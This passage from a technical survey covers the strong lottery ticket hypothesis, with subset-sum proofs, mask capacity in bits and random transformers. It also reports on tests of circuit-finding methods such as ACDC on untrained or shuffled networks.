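The proof tracks the share $p$ of targets that some subset of the draws so far can reach. A new draw $X$ keeps the old sums and adds a copy of them shifted by $X$. Part of that copy lands outside the range or on targets already reached, so $p$ less than doubles. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, use whole numbers instead of continuous ones and show that the expected gain is at least about $\frac{1}{4}p(1-p)$ per draw. While $p$ is small, this means it grows by almost a quarter with each draw. At that average rate, about 20 draws take it from 1% to half of all targets, after which the unreached share shrinks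 at a similar pace.

Orseau and colleagues obtained their logarithmic bound differently, by drawing the random weights from a distribution that strongly favours values near zero. The draws can then be combined like the digits of a number, with one large piece and successively smaller corrections. In the example with ten layers of 100 neurons, this lowers the bound from $2\times10^{15}$ random neurons per target weight to 630. They suspected that evenly distributed weights would also work but could not prove it. Pensia and colleagues proved it using Lueker's theorem.

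Pensia and colleagues also tried subset sums on a trained network that reads handwritten digits. They gave a solver about 21 random numbers for each of the network's 397,000 weights, and it approximated all of them using 3,725,871 numbers in total. Accuracy stayed at 97.19%, which confirms that the sums are precise enough. The job took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores, even though the solver could copy the trained weights, which a search that starts from training examples would not have.

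*Quantization vs Pruning* (Kumar and Natale, 2025) proves that a pruned network can equal its target exactly when weights have limited precision, as they do on computers. The proof uses a known threshold in number partitioning, a closely related problem. With $n$ random whole numbers no larger than $M$, there are typically a great many exact solutions when $\log_2 M$ is below $n$, and none when it is above. For numbers up to 32,768, the threshold is around $n = 15$. The later paper by Kumar and colleagues derives the exact and approximate results from a single theorem, with a much smaller probability of failure.

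A little training further reduces the number of draws needed. Xiong, Liao and Kyrillidis (2022), in *Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with ε-perturbation*, let each random weight shift by a limited amount before pruning. Allowing shifts of up to 0.5 cuts one of the two terms in their bound on the required draws by about 45%. In their experiments, gradient descent found useful shifts, and networks whose weights could shift further were more accurate after pruning.

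### From one weight to a whole network

A subset sum has to pass through ReLU neurons before it can replace a weight. Suppose the target weight $w$ multiplies an input $x$. Pensia and colleagues put a layer of random neurons between the input and the output. A neuron with incoming weight $a$ and outgoing weight $b$ contributes

$$b\max(0, ax)$$

If $a$ is positive, this equals $abx$ for positive $x$ and zero for negative $x$. The neurons that the mask keeps therefore contribute $(\sum a_i b_i)\,x$ when $x$ is positive, so the search has to pick neurons whose products $a_i b_i$ add up to about $w$. It also has to pick a second group, with negative incoming weights, that responds only when $x$ is negative and whose products also add up to about $w$. The two groups together give approximately $wx$ for either sign of $x$.

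The sum 0.81 − 0.52 + 0.07, for instance, could come from three neurons with incoming weights 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and outgoing weights 0.9, −0.65 and 0.1. At $x = 0.5$ they contribute 0.405, −0.26 and 0.035, which add up to 0.18, or 0.36 times the input.

For a full layer, each input gets its own block of random neurons. All the outputs share these blocks, and each output has its own mask over the outgoing weights. Because of this sharing, the random layer needs to be wider than the target layer only by the logarithmic factor. Each target layer takes up two random layers, which is why the random network is twice as deep. Pensia and colleagues conclude that a random network with $2L$ layers and width

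$$C\,d\,\log\frac{d^2L}{\min\{\varepsilon,\delta\}}$$

contains approximations to every ReLU network with width $d$ and $L$ layers, as long as no target layer can make a signal longer. They also prove that, for two-layer networks, a width below the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is too small. A network must have at least as many masks as there are distinguishable targets, and narrower networks have too few.

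The $L$ and $d^2$ inside the logarithm are there because small errors in individual weights accumulate. Let $W_i$ be the target's weights in layer $i$, $\hat W_i$ their approximations, $s_{i-1}$ the target's signal entering the layer, and $E_i$ the error after it. Orseau and colleagues show that, for ReLU networks,

$$E_i \;\le\; \|\hat W_i\|\,E_{i-1} \;+\; \|W_i-\hat W_i\|\,\|s_{i-1}\|$$

The first term carries earlier errors forward, and the second adds the layer's own error. If $\|\hat W_i\|$ is at most 1, errors add up across layers without being amplified. To keep the total error within 0.01 in the network with ten layers of 100 neurons, each weight's error can then be at most about $4\times10^{-7}$. That is roughly 27,000 times stricter than 0.01, but it takes only about 15 more draws, because each draw doubles the number of sums.

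If the layers can amplify signals, errors grow as they pass through each layer, and the error allowed in each weight may shrink exponentially with depth. Even so, the bound of Orseau and colleagues rises only from 630 to 2,450 neurons per target weight in this example.

### Attention heads

These theorems do not cover transformers, because attention heads multiply signals from different tokens together. Otsuka and colleagues proved the first version for multi-head attention, which runs several heads in parallel and sums their outputs.

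A head decides how strongly one token attends to another by computing $x_i^{\top} W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j$, up to a scaling factor. Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two tokens' lists of numbers, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key weights. Only the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ affects the result, so the random head does not have to imitate the two target matrices separately. It could not do so anyway, since a mask can only leave an entry of a random matrix unchanged or set it to zero. Each entry of a product of two random matrices, however, is a sum over the head's hidden dimensions:

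$$(W_QW_K^{\top})_{ab}=\sum_h (W_Q)_{ah}(W_K)_{bh}$$

Masks can drop terms from this sum, so choosing a mask is again a subset-sum problem. The value and output weights, which determine what the head copies and where it writes the result, form a second product of the same kind. Each head already contains both pairs of matrices, so no extra layers are needed.

Let $d$ be the length of a token's list of numbers, $H$ the number of heads, and $\alpha$ a bound on the inputs. If the target's matrices cannot make a signal longer, a random attention layer contains a good approximation with high probability when the hidden dimension for queries and keys is at least

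$$C\,d\,\log\frac{8H\alpha^3d^{3/2}}{\varepsilon}$$

The condition for values and outputs is similar. GPT-2 Small's heads are much too narrow to meet the theorem's conditions. The model represents each token as a list of 768 numbers, and each head has 64 hidden dimensions, so the heads would have to be 12 times wider even ignoring the logarithm and the unspecified constant $C$. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a random GPT-2 Small contains a copy of the trained one.

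Otsuka and colleagues extended the proof to whole transformers, but without the normalisation layers that rescale signals in real models. The required width also grows with the number of blocks, because errors accumulate from one block to the next.

One test of the theorem used a small synthetic task, in which the model receives points moving around a circle at constant speed and has to estimate the speed. A subset-sum method pruned 100 random single-head models to imitate a given target head. The error fell roughly as $0.8\,e^{-0.06n}$, where $n$ is the hidden dimension, so about 12 extra dimensions halved it. Longer inputs did not make the error grow without limit. Adding blocks raised the error, but it still fell at about the same rate as the model widened. These results match the predicted scaling. As in the digit experiment, the method had access to the target's weights, and in the test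 with several blocks the target was itself untrained.

### Sparse subnetworks need wider random networks

Published circuits are usually very sparse. ACDC's circuit for the year task, for example, kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. The subset-sum theorems do not guarantee subnetworks this sparse. Natale and colleagues show that when the random network is larger than the target only by the logarithmic factor, the ticket must keep a constant share of the random weights. The first theorem, by Malach and colleagues, gives much sparser tickets but requires a far larger random network.

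The reason is that a fixed number of draws offers the most subsets when about half of them are kept. To have at least 1,000 different subsets to choose from, one needs the following number of draws:

| Weights kept | Draws needed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 46% |
| 4 | 14 | 29% |
| 3 | 20 | 15% |
| 2 | 46 | 4% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Natale and colleagues turned this into a general rule by proving a version of Lueker's theorem for subsets of a fixed size. If $\gamma$ is the share of weights kept, the number of random weights per target weight grows in proportion to $1/H_2(\gamma)$, apart from logarithmic factors, where

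$$H_2(\gamma)=-\gamma\log_2\gamma-(1-\gamma)\log_2(1-\gamma)$$

This quantity is 1 when half the weights are kept, about 0.08 when 1% are kept, and about 0.011 when 0.1% are kept. Keeping 1% therefore requires about 12 times as many random weights as keeping half, and keeping 0.1% requires about 88 times as many. A lower bound in the same paper nearly matches the rule, so a better proof could not reduce these requirements much.

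The abundance of random subnetworks is therefore a weaker explanation for a very sparse mask that works than for one that keeps half the weights. However, researchers usually report circuit size as a percentage of edges or heads, while the theorem is about weights. The 26 heads in the IOI circuit contain about five million weights, but the researchers kept or removed each head as a whole, so those weights account for only 26 of the 144 choices they could make about heads.

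### From weights to neurons and heads

The theorems depend on masks that can delete some of a neuron's weights and keep others. Malach and colleagues showed that masks that can remove only whole neurons are much less powerful. In a network with one hidden layer, applying such a mask is about as powerful as leaving the hidden layer random and training only the output weights. Earlier work had found that this kind of model can need exponentially many neurons to imitate a single ReLU neuron, though those results relied on the target neuron having a large bias (a constant added to its input).

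Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026), in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, removed the bias and still found a large gap. To imitate one ReLU neuron with $d$ inputs to within an error of $\varepsilon$, weight masks need on the order of $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$ random hidden neurons. Neuron masks need at least on the order of $d/\varepsilon$, unless the number of neurons is exponential in $d$. With 100 inputs and an error of 0.0001, ignoring constants, that is about 1,400 neurons for weight masks and a million for neuron masks. The lower bound applies when the output weights are all 1 or otherwise bounded away from zero. For normally distributed output weights, they prove a weaker bound that grows just as fast with $1/\varepsilon$.

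The proof is based on where each neuron's output bends. A ReLU neuron's output is flat on one side of a boundary and sloped on the other. The target has one such bend, so the kept neurons must include one that bends in almost exactly the same place, and all other bends must cancel. A weight mask can change a random neuron's boundary by deleting some of its inputs, but a neuron mask leaves the boundaries of the kept neurons unchanged.

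Large enough random networks still contain winning tickets when the mask removes weights in blocks instead of one at a time. *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (da Cunha, D'Amore and Natale, 2023) proves this for image networks. The random network has to be polynomially larger than the target, compared with a logarithmic factor when the mask removes single weights.

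None of these theorems covers the usual search for circuits in a transformer, which keeps a few heads or edges of a model whose size is already fixed. The counting behind the lower bounds suggests how much weaker such a search is. GPT-2 Small has $2^{156}$ possible masks over its heads and MLP layers. Approximating every permitted 768-by-768 weight matrix to within 0.01 would take on the order of $50^{589{,}824}$ different masks, so head masks cannot imitate arbitrary networks. The search could still succeed on one narrow task, such as choosing between two names, because many different networks could do that task. Experiments are needed to find out whether a random transformer's heads contain such a circuit.

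### Existence does not make the mask easy to find

The proofs also assume an ideal search. Malach and colleagues point out that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient method can find the best weight mask for every kind of data. Such a method would also solve the general problem of fitting a small neural network to data, which is believed to be intractable in the worst case. Orseau and colleagues conclude that "Pruning is as hard as learning" from a simplified network with binary weights.

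Worst cases may be rare in practice, and edge-popup finds good masks on ordinary image tasks, although no theorem guarantees that it will. Christopherson and colleagues think it will probably fail from some unlucky starting scores, whatever share of each layer the user keeps. Natale and colleagues mention experiments by Fischer and Burkholz, who planted sparse tickets in random networks and then ran search algorithms on those networks. The results suggested that sparse tickets usually exist for common tasks and that the limitation is in the algorithms.

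It should therefore not be surprising when a search over single weights in a wide random network succeeds. The theorem of Pensia and colleagues covers all permitted targets at once, and reversing the sign of a target's last layer gives another permitted target. The same random network therefore contains both a subnetwork for a task and one that gives the opposite answers, and the two differ only in their masks.

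## How much of the task does the search itself supply?

Choosing a mask with labelled examples is a form of learning. A random network's weights have no connection to any task, so whatever makes the masked network better at one task than another must come from the mask. Zhou and colleagues note that a binary mask and a random seed are enough to store the network. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) uses this to handle thousands of tasks with one random network, learning a separate mask for each.

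### How many bits a mask can hold

If a search can return any of $M$ masks, its choice carries at most $\log_2 M$ bits of information. For masks that keep $k$ of $n$ units, this capacity is

$$B=\log_2\binom{n}{k}\approx n\,H_2(k/n)$$

where $H_2$ is the same function as in the rule for sparse tickets.

Capacity limits how much a search can memorise. Suppose someone labels $N$ inputs "yes" or "no" by flipping a fair coin for each. In a fixed network each mask produces one list of answers, so a search with $B$ bits of capacity can produce at most $2^B$ of the $2^N$ equally likely lists. The probability that some mask gets every label right is therefore at most $2^{B-N}$. With 700 bits of capacity and 720 labels, that is less than one in a million.

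ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and Ramanujan and colleagues kept 30% of them. Since $H_2(0.3)$ is about 0.88, their search had a capacity of about 22 million bits. ImageNet's training labels contain roughly 13 million bits, because there are about 1.28 million training images and naming one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits. In principle, the mask could encode every training label and still have about 9 million bits left.

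ACDC's circuit for the year task is far below this. Choosing 68 edges from 32,000 takes about 700 bits, enough to store about 70 ImageNet labels. Other searches fall in between:

| Search | Choice | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, whole weight matrices | any of 72 | 72 |
| GPT-2 Small, heads | 26 of 144 | 95 |
| GPT-2 Small, heads and MLP layers | any of 156 | 156 |
| GPT-2 Small, edges | 68 of 32,000 | 700 |
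| CodeLlama-13B, edges | 0.04% of 3.88 million | 20,000 |
| BERT, neurons | any of 55,000 | 55,000 |
| ResNet-50, weights | 30% of 25 million | 22 million |
| BERT, weights | any of 42 million | 42 million |

These figures are all upper bounds, because many masks compute nearly the same function and no practical search can reach every mask. ACDC makes a single greedy pass over the edges, so one run probably uses much less than 700 bits.

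Repeating the search increases the amount of information about the task it uses. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC over a range of thresholds, which produces circuits of different sizes. If a researcher tries 20 thresholds with five random seeds each and reports the best of the 100 results, that selection can add up to $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. Letting the circuit size vary adds at most another 15 bits. In experiments on untrained networks, a new seed may also mean new random weights, which gives the search another chance to find a network that happens to suit the task.

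### Fine and coarse masks

Let $q$ be the probability that a particular mask does the task in a newly drawn random network. The probability that at least one mask does it is at most $2^B q$. This bound holds even though the masks share weights, which was the problem with the informal counting argument for strong lottery tickets.

GPT-2 Small has about $10^{47}$ possible masks over its heads and MLP layers, and about $10^{210}$ ways to choose 68 edges. ResNet-50 has about $10^{6{,}600{,}000}$ ways to keep 30% of its weights. If $q$ were $10^{-60}$, a random GPT-2 Small would have less than a one in a trillion chance of containing a working circuit made of heads and MLP layers. The bound would not rule out a circuit made of edges, let alone one made of single weights.

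The success of random subnetworks on ImageNet is therefore a serious problem for interpreting weight-level masks, and a much smaller one for interpreting circuits of edges or heads. Such circuits are still open to some doubt because $q$ is unknown for real tasks and a simple task may need very few bits. If random heads happened to provide suitable parts for indirect object identification, a few dozen bits might be enough to select them.

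Low capacity also makes success on a trained model more informative. Cao and colleagues also counted one bit per mask entry. With only 72 bits, their method reached high accuracy at labelling parts of speech and parsing sentences in pretrained BERT. A conventional probe, which trains a small new network on BERT's outputs, became much less accurate when they restricted it to about 20,000 bits. The 72 yes-or-no choices probably could not contain much English grammar, so most of it must have been in BERT's weights or in the classifier that Cao and colleagues trained on top. That classifier has thousands of adjustable numbers, which are not included in the 72 bits.

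### Testing on new examples

The usual check for memorisation is to test on examples that the search did not use. For a finite set of masks, a standard bound from learning theory limits how far accuracy on the search examples can differ from accuracy on new ones. With $N$ examples and probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap for every mask is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

For 700 bits and 10,000 prompts, with $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 16 percentage points. For the ResNet-50 mask, it is over 240 percentage points, which is too large to rule anything out.

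The ResNet-50 mask nevertheless correctly classified 68.6% of ImageNet's validation images, which the search had not used. A search with room to memorise its training labels can thus learn something more general, as ordinary training can. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) recounts that neural networks can fit completely arbitrary labels but generalise well when the labels are real. In its own experiments, networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels agreed on the training images but still differed substantially on new ones.

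High accuracy on new examples is good evidence that a masked network follows some general rule, but it doesn't show where the rule came from. The search may have found a mechanism that training had already built or assembled one from random parts. Ramanujan and colleagues' masked networks generalised to new images without any training before the search, so such a test cannot distinguish the two cases.

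### Counting information as parameters

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, treat the information in a mask as extra parameters. They wanted to explain why sparse, trainable subnetworks exist at the start of training but researchers struggle to find them without training the full network. For networks with a finite number of possible weight settings, they define the effective number of parameters as

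$$p_{\text{eff}} = I(m; D) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 N_m\big]$$

Here $I(m;D)$ is the mutual information between the mask $m$ and the training data $D$, the average number of bits the mask carries about the data. $N_m$ is the number of settings the weights can take once the mask is fixed. In an original lottery ticket, training adjusts the surviving weights, so the second term is roughly the number of weights kept, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a strong lottery ticket, the weights have only one setting, so the second term is zero ($\log_2 1 = 0$) and all of the effective parameters come from the mask.

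They use this count in a theorem about fitting noisy data. Suppose a network has $n$ training examples, each a list of $d$ numbers, and its average squared error on them is below the noise level by at least $\epsilon$. The network must then have learned some of the noise. Under certain assumptions about the data, its output must somewhere change at a rate of at least about

$$\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p_{\text{eff}}}}$$

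again ignoring logarithmic factors. A network with few effective parameters can fit the noise only with a steep, erratic function, which is likely to be fragile. Cutting the effective parameters by a factor of 100 makes the minimum steepness ten times greater.

A mask chosen without looking at the data adds nothing to $p_{\text{eff}}$, while one chosen by training can add a lot. A mask can hold up to 5.7 bits per kept weight when 5% of weights are kept, and up to 8.1 when 1% are kept. Two networks with the same number of weights can therefore have very different values of $p_{\text{eff}}$. Kumar, Luo and Sellke point out that testing every possible subnetwork on the data and keeping the best would not avoid this, even though nothing is trained, because the choice makes the mask depend on the data. They add that methods such as edge-popup also increase the mutual information between the mask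 and the data.

One example uses no trained weights. A network has one hidden layer of random neurons, and the search can only keep or remove whole neurons. The task is to memorise $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, each with a random label. If the layer is exponentially large, every data point has some neuron whose random weights point in almost the same direction, and a fixed negative bias keeps that neuron inactive for all the other points. The mask keeps one such neuron per point, so the network memorises the data with only $n$ neurons. The mask contains on the order of $nd$ bits of information about the data, much more than one bit per neuron kept. Restricting the search to whole neurons therefore does not by itself prevent it from supplying the task. Such masks have low capacity in real networks because real networks have far fewer neurons than this one.

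Kumar, Luo and Sellke also tested how many noisy examples a pruned network could memorise after they trained its surviving weights. They used random points with random labels, clothing pictures with added noise, and a noisy version of CIFAR-10. With the same number of weights kept, networks pruned by the original lottery ticket procedure could memorise more than networks pruned before training by methods such as SNIP. This fits the theory, although memorisation measures mutual information only indirectly. They could estimate mutual information directly only in networks with 21 parameters. Masks that came from training had more of it there too, but pruning had often removed entire layers, and they do not consider the result representative.

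The theorem applies only to networks that fit noise in their training data. Kumar, Luo and Sellke point out that large language models are usually trained on each example once and don't fit the noise.

Mutual information is also difficult to apply to circuits because it depends on what varies. Suppose a search on an untrained network returns the same mask for every fresh sample of prompts from one task. Then $I(m;D)$ is zero, because the mask carries no information about which sample the search used, even though the search may have built the entire mechanism. To capture the search's contribution, $D$ has to range over different tasks as well as different samples. In *Supermasks in Superposition*, for example, the masks change with the task while the random weights stay the same.

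### Training only the embeddings

Masks are one of several ways to get a random network to do a task. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, removed nothing and instead changed how information enters and leaves the network. They froze a transformer's attention and MLP layers at their random starting values. They trained only the embeddings, for both tokens and positions, and the unembedding, the output layer that produces the scores for the next token. They call this a random transformer and tested it on four tasks:

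- **Modular addition:** add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 199.
- **Needle in a haystack:** read up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then give the value that belongs to a certain marker.
- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers, starting from the last digit.
- **Parenthesis balancing:** decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

The table gives the median test accuracy over ten runs. All models have two layers, and the width is how many numbers represent each token. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads its input one token at a time.

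| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 | Fully trained LSTM, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% | 99.5% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

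The random transformer solved all four tasks at the larger width but did badly on most of them at width 16. This resembles the finding that masks work better on wider random networks. Zhong and Andreas attribute the fully trained transformer's 92.3% on parentheses to imperfect training settings.

Parenthesis balancing was a weak test. When Zhong and Andreas replaced attention with a plain sum over the earlier tokens, the model still scored 97.3%. With the same replacement, it scored only 17.7% on the needle task and 26.4% on decimal addition, so those two tasks depend on attention.

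Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random model can already do these tasks, "up to a choice of encoding scheme". It is unclear how much the encoding contributes. For modular addition, they trained the embeddings and unembedding, about 204,000 parameters, and froze the other 25.2 million. In a separate memorisation test, a smaller random transformer stored 0.41 bits per trained parameter. At that rate, the embeddings and unembedding could hold about 84,000 bits, too few to store the roughly 287,000 bits in the training answers. This limit and the perfect score on new sums suggest that the model computes the answers.

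Training the embeddings mattered more than training the unembedding. With only the embeddings trained, the model solved every task except modular addition, where its test accuracy was 1.2%. With only the unembedding trained, test accuracy was 0.4% on modular addition, 17.7% on the needle task and 27.3% on decimal addition. Good embeddings can evidently get the random layers to do useful computation, while training the unembedding alone recovers little of it.

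The resulting models also resembled trained models internally. On the needle task, a head in the first layer attended from each value to its marker, and a head in the second layer attended from the final marker to the correct value. This pattern, called an induction head, is among the best-known circuits in trained transformers, but here the heads' weights were random. On modular addition, the embeddings arranged the numbers in a circle, as they do in fully trained models. Zhong and Andreas therefore warn that studying a model's weight matrices without its behaviour on natural data may reveal only a limited amount about what it has learned.

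### Where random transformers failed

Random transformers did much worse when they had to store many unrelated facts. Zhong and Andreas gave models of width 128 a list of 262,144 pairs of integers, each with a randomly chosen number to recall. The fully trained model recalled 80.5% of them and the random transformer 4.5%. The fully trained model stored 2.88 bits per trained parameter, and the random transformer stored 0.41.

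Language was also difficult. On TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, a random transformer with about 10 million trained parameters reached a loss of 2.64. The best fully trained models reached 1.35, and a fully trained model with about 0.7 million parameters roughly matched the random transformer. The random transformer's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on the subject, but made little sense. Its loss was worse with four layers than with two.

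Zhong and Andreas explain both the successes and the failures with what they call subspace selection. A hidden state is a list of hundreds of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. They argue that the trained embeddings confine the hidden states to a few of these dimensions, where the random layers happen to compute the right thing. Simple tasks fit into such a small subspace. By their construction, modular addition needs at most six dimensions, whereas memorising thousands of facts needs many.

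In the random transformer for modular addition, the ten most important directions accounted for 63.6% of the variation in the hidden states after the first layer. The ten most variable neurons accounted for only 3.3%, so each direction is spread across many neurons. A search that keeps or removes neurons could easily miss a computation that uses such directions.

On the needle task, the ten directions covered 30.0% of the variation in the random transformer and 83.5% in the fully trained one, so random transformers do not always use a smaller subspace than trained ones. The account has better support from a more direct test, in which Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings of random transformers to imitate other, smaller random transformers. The error rose sharply as the width of the target went from 12 to 16 to 32.

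### What later work has added

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze different parts of the transformer to see which ones need training. With only the query and key weights frozen, the model still formed induction heads and got 97.0% on a version of the needle task, against 100% for the fully trained model. When each attention layer instead used a fixed random pattern that did not depend on the input, accuracy fell to 11.2%. Attention has to respond to the input, but a head's own query and key weights can stay random because training can shape the signals that reach the head.

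Dong and colleagues also repeated the memorisation test. Freezing the MLP layers reduced accuracy from 100% to 19%, while freezing the query and key weights reduced it only to 69%. The frozen MLP layers may therefore explain much of the random transformer's poor memory. Dong and colleagues trace the small subspaces to representation collapse, in which the hidden states of different tokens become more alike with each random layer. This collapse would also explain why extra layers did not help with the stories.

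Success with random layers evidently depends on the task and the set-up. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports tests of a frozen, random six-layer transformer with two random seeds. On a task based on a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule, the transformer's loss stayed at chance for 50,000 training steps. It partly learned copying and addition, but did worse than frozen layers from Gemma, a pretrained language model.

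*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examines how much the embeddings contribute when models learn to identify who did what to whom in a sentence. With trainable embeddings, models with pretrained layers beat models with random layers by 12 to 19 points on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. When the researchers froze every token's embedding except one separator's, the gap in the two larger models shrank to 3 or 4 points. Much of the pretrained layers' apparent advantage depended on adapting the embeddings to them.

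Other work leaves even the embeddings alone and changes only the prompt. *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* proves that one attention module with specially constructed weights can carry out a class of algorithms, with the prompt selecting which one. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that almost any random transformer with a single attention layer can approximate any function from a broad class of continuous functions, given a suitable soft prompt. A soft prompt consists of freely chosen lists of numbers instead of words.

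Their proof shows how to build the prompt. Take $n$ points $x_i$ where the function's value $y_i$ is known. For each point, solve a set of linear equations to find a prompt vector that makes the random attention layer compute approximately

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}}$$

This is an average of the known values that gives more weight to points near $x$, with $h$ setting how quickly the weight falls off with distance. The approximation improves as the prompt gets longer. Hsu and Lai describe pretraining as optional in this sense, but each prompt vector encodes one known example of the function. Everything specific to the function therefore comes from the prompt, while the random layer provides a general way of averaging examples.

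## Do circuit-finding methods succeed on untrained or scrambled transformers?

Circuit-finding methods rarely fail completely on untrained or scrambled transformers, but they usually do better on trained ones. The evidence is fairly thin and comes mostly from BERT, very small transformers and, since 2026, speech models. The results depend a lot on what the researchers trained alongside the mask and how much of the trained model they kept when they reset it.

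### BERT with its weights reset

The oldest of these tests dates from 2021 and used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Cao and colleagues trained masks over BERT's neurons for three tasks: labelling parts of speech, parsing sentences (working out which word depends on which) and finding named entities such as people and places. They wanted to check that the masks revealed what BERT had learned in pretraining and did not simply learn the tasks themselves.

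They then repeated the search on two copies of BERT, one with random weights everywhere and one that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights in the encoder (the attention and MLP layers above the embeddings). For comparison, they trained a classifier with one hidden layer on the outputs of the unmasked network, and separately fine-tuned all the weights. The scores are accuracy for parts of speech, the share of words attached correctly for parsing, and F1 for named entities.

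| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Neuron mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | Classifier, no mask | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| | Fine-tuning | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Parsing | Neuron mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | Classifier, no mask | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| | Fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Named entities | Neuron mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
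| | Classifier, no mask | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
| | Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

Resetting the encoder lowered the masks' scores by only 6 points on parts of speech, but by 33 on parsing and 20 on named entities. The part-of-speech score fell so little because many words have one usual part of speech. "The" is an article in any sentence, and the trained embedding for "the" contains that information. The residual stream carries the embedding past the random layers to the output. Parsing depends on the surrounding words, and a random encoder has not learned to combine them usefully.

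When the embeddings are also reset, each word still has its own random list of numbers. An output layer can presumably learn the usual tags of common words from these lists, but it cannot apply what it learns about one word to similar words.

All these figures are harder to interpret because Cao and colleagues trained the output layer, or head, together with the mask. For parts of speech, a linear head could account for much of the score by itself. With the encoder reset, a trained classifier without any mask came within 1.3 points of the mask on every task, so the mask may have added very little. Fine-tuning the same reset network reached 79.1 on parsing, 25 points more than the mask, so the labelled sentences could have been used to train a much better parser than the search found.

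Cao and colleagues present low scores on reset networks as an advantage of masks over classifiers, since a good method should not find structure in a network that has none. Their results clearly support this in only one case, named entities with everything reset, where the mask scored 30.8 and the classifier 53.3. On parts of speech, the mask scored slightly higher than the classifier on both damaged copies.

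The location of the surviving weights is better evidence that the masks picked up something BERT had learned. To locate these weights, the researchers raised the size penalty as far as they could while keeping accuracy within 10% of fine-tuning. In trained BERT, the surviving weights were concentrated in the lowest layers for parts of speech, higher layers for parsing and still higher layers for named entities. Earlier researchers had found the same order by training a classifier on each layer. In the reset encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly across all layers, as expected if no random layer is more useful than another. A localised mask therefore suggests that the search responded to structure from training, though it does not show that BERT uses those weights in the same way when nothing is masked.

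### ACDC on shuffled weights

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues ran a similar check on three circuit-finding methods: ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning), which scores importance using gradients. They cited the random subnetworks of Ramanujan and colleagues as a reason for the check. They argued that if a method finds a circuit for a behaviour in a network that doesn't have the behaviour, it will probably also include spurious components when it searches a normal network. They also removed the trained output head from subnetwork probing, so the mask was the only part being trained.

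They reset the networks by shuffling the weights instead of drawing new random ones, permuting the head dimension of each layer's query, key and value matrices and the bias terms of each MLP layer. This keeps the same numbers and roughly the same average signal size in each layer, but it breaks the attention heads because the weights no longer match each other. For example, suppose a query has the entries 2 and 0, and a key has the entries 3 and 0. Their product is $2 \times 3 + 0 \times 0 = 6$, so the token attends strongly. If a shuffle swaps the key's two entries, the product becomes $2 \times 0 + 0 \times 3 = 0$.

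The main test used a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads, no MLP layers and 305 edges. The task was induction, which means continuing a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. For example, if "Vernon Dursley" has already appeared, the model should complete "Petunia Durs" with "ley". The prompts were 40 passages of web text, each 300 tokens long.

Conmy and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the intact trained model's output, not the scrambled network's. The search therefore scored well if it made the scrambled network behave like the trained one.

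All three methods reached a much lower divergence on the trained network than on the scrambled one. However, HISP and subnetwork probing could partly fit the scrambled network with zero ablation, and subnetwork probing could also do so to some extent with corrupted-input ablation. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

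The size of the search space does not explain this, because ACDC had the most possible masks and was the only method that did not fit the scrambled network. It chose among 305 edges, while the other two methods kept or removed whole components, of which this small model has far fewer.

A partial fit may also involve no induction. If a search zeroes every head in this model, the direct path from the embeddings to the output layer can still predict a likely next token from the current one. Zeroing scrambled heads could therefore lower the divergence just by removing their noise. With corrupted-input ablation, the removed heads still add scrambled signals from another prompt. Conmy and colleagues were unsure why zero ablation gave better scores on both trained and scrambled networks. They suggest that zeroing may do more to disable components that work against the task, like unit B in the two-unit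 network.

They also ran searches that optimised each task's own score instead of KL divergence. On the scrambled networks, this score hardly changed with the number of edges kept, which they regard as a good sign. However, these searches could overshoot the model's own performance, as the early version of ACDC did. For indirect object identification, some small subgraphs reached a logit difference above 15, compared with about 4 for GPT-2 Small.

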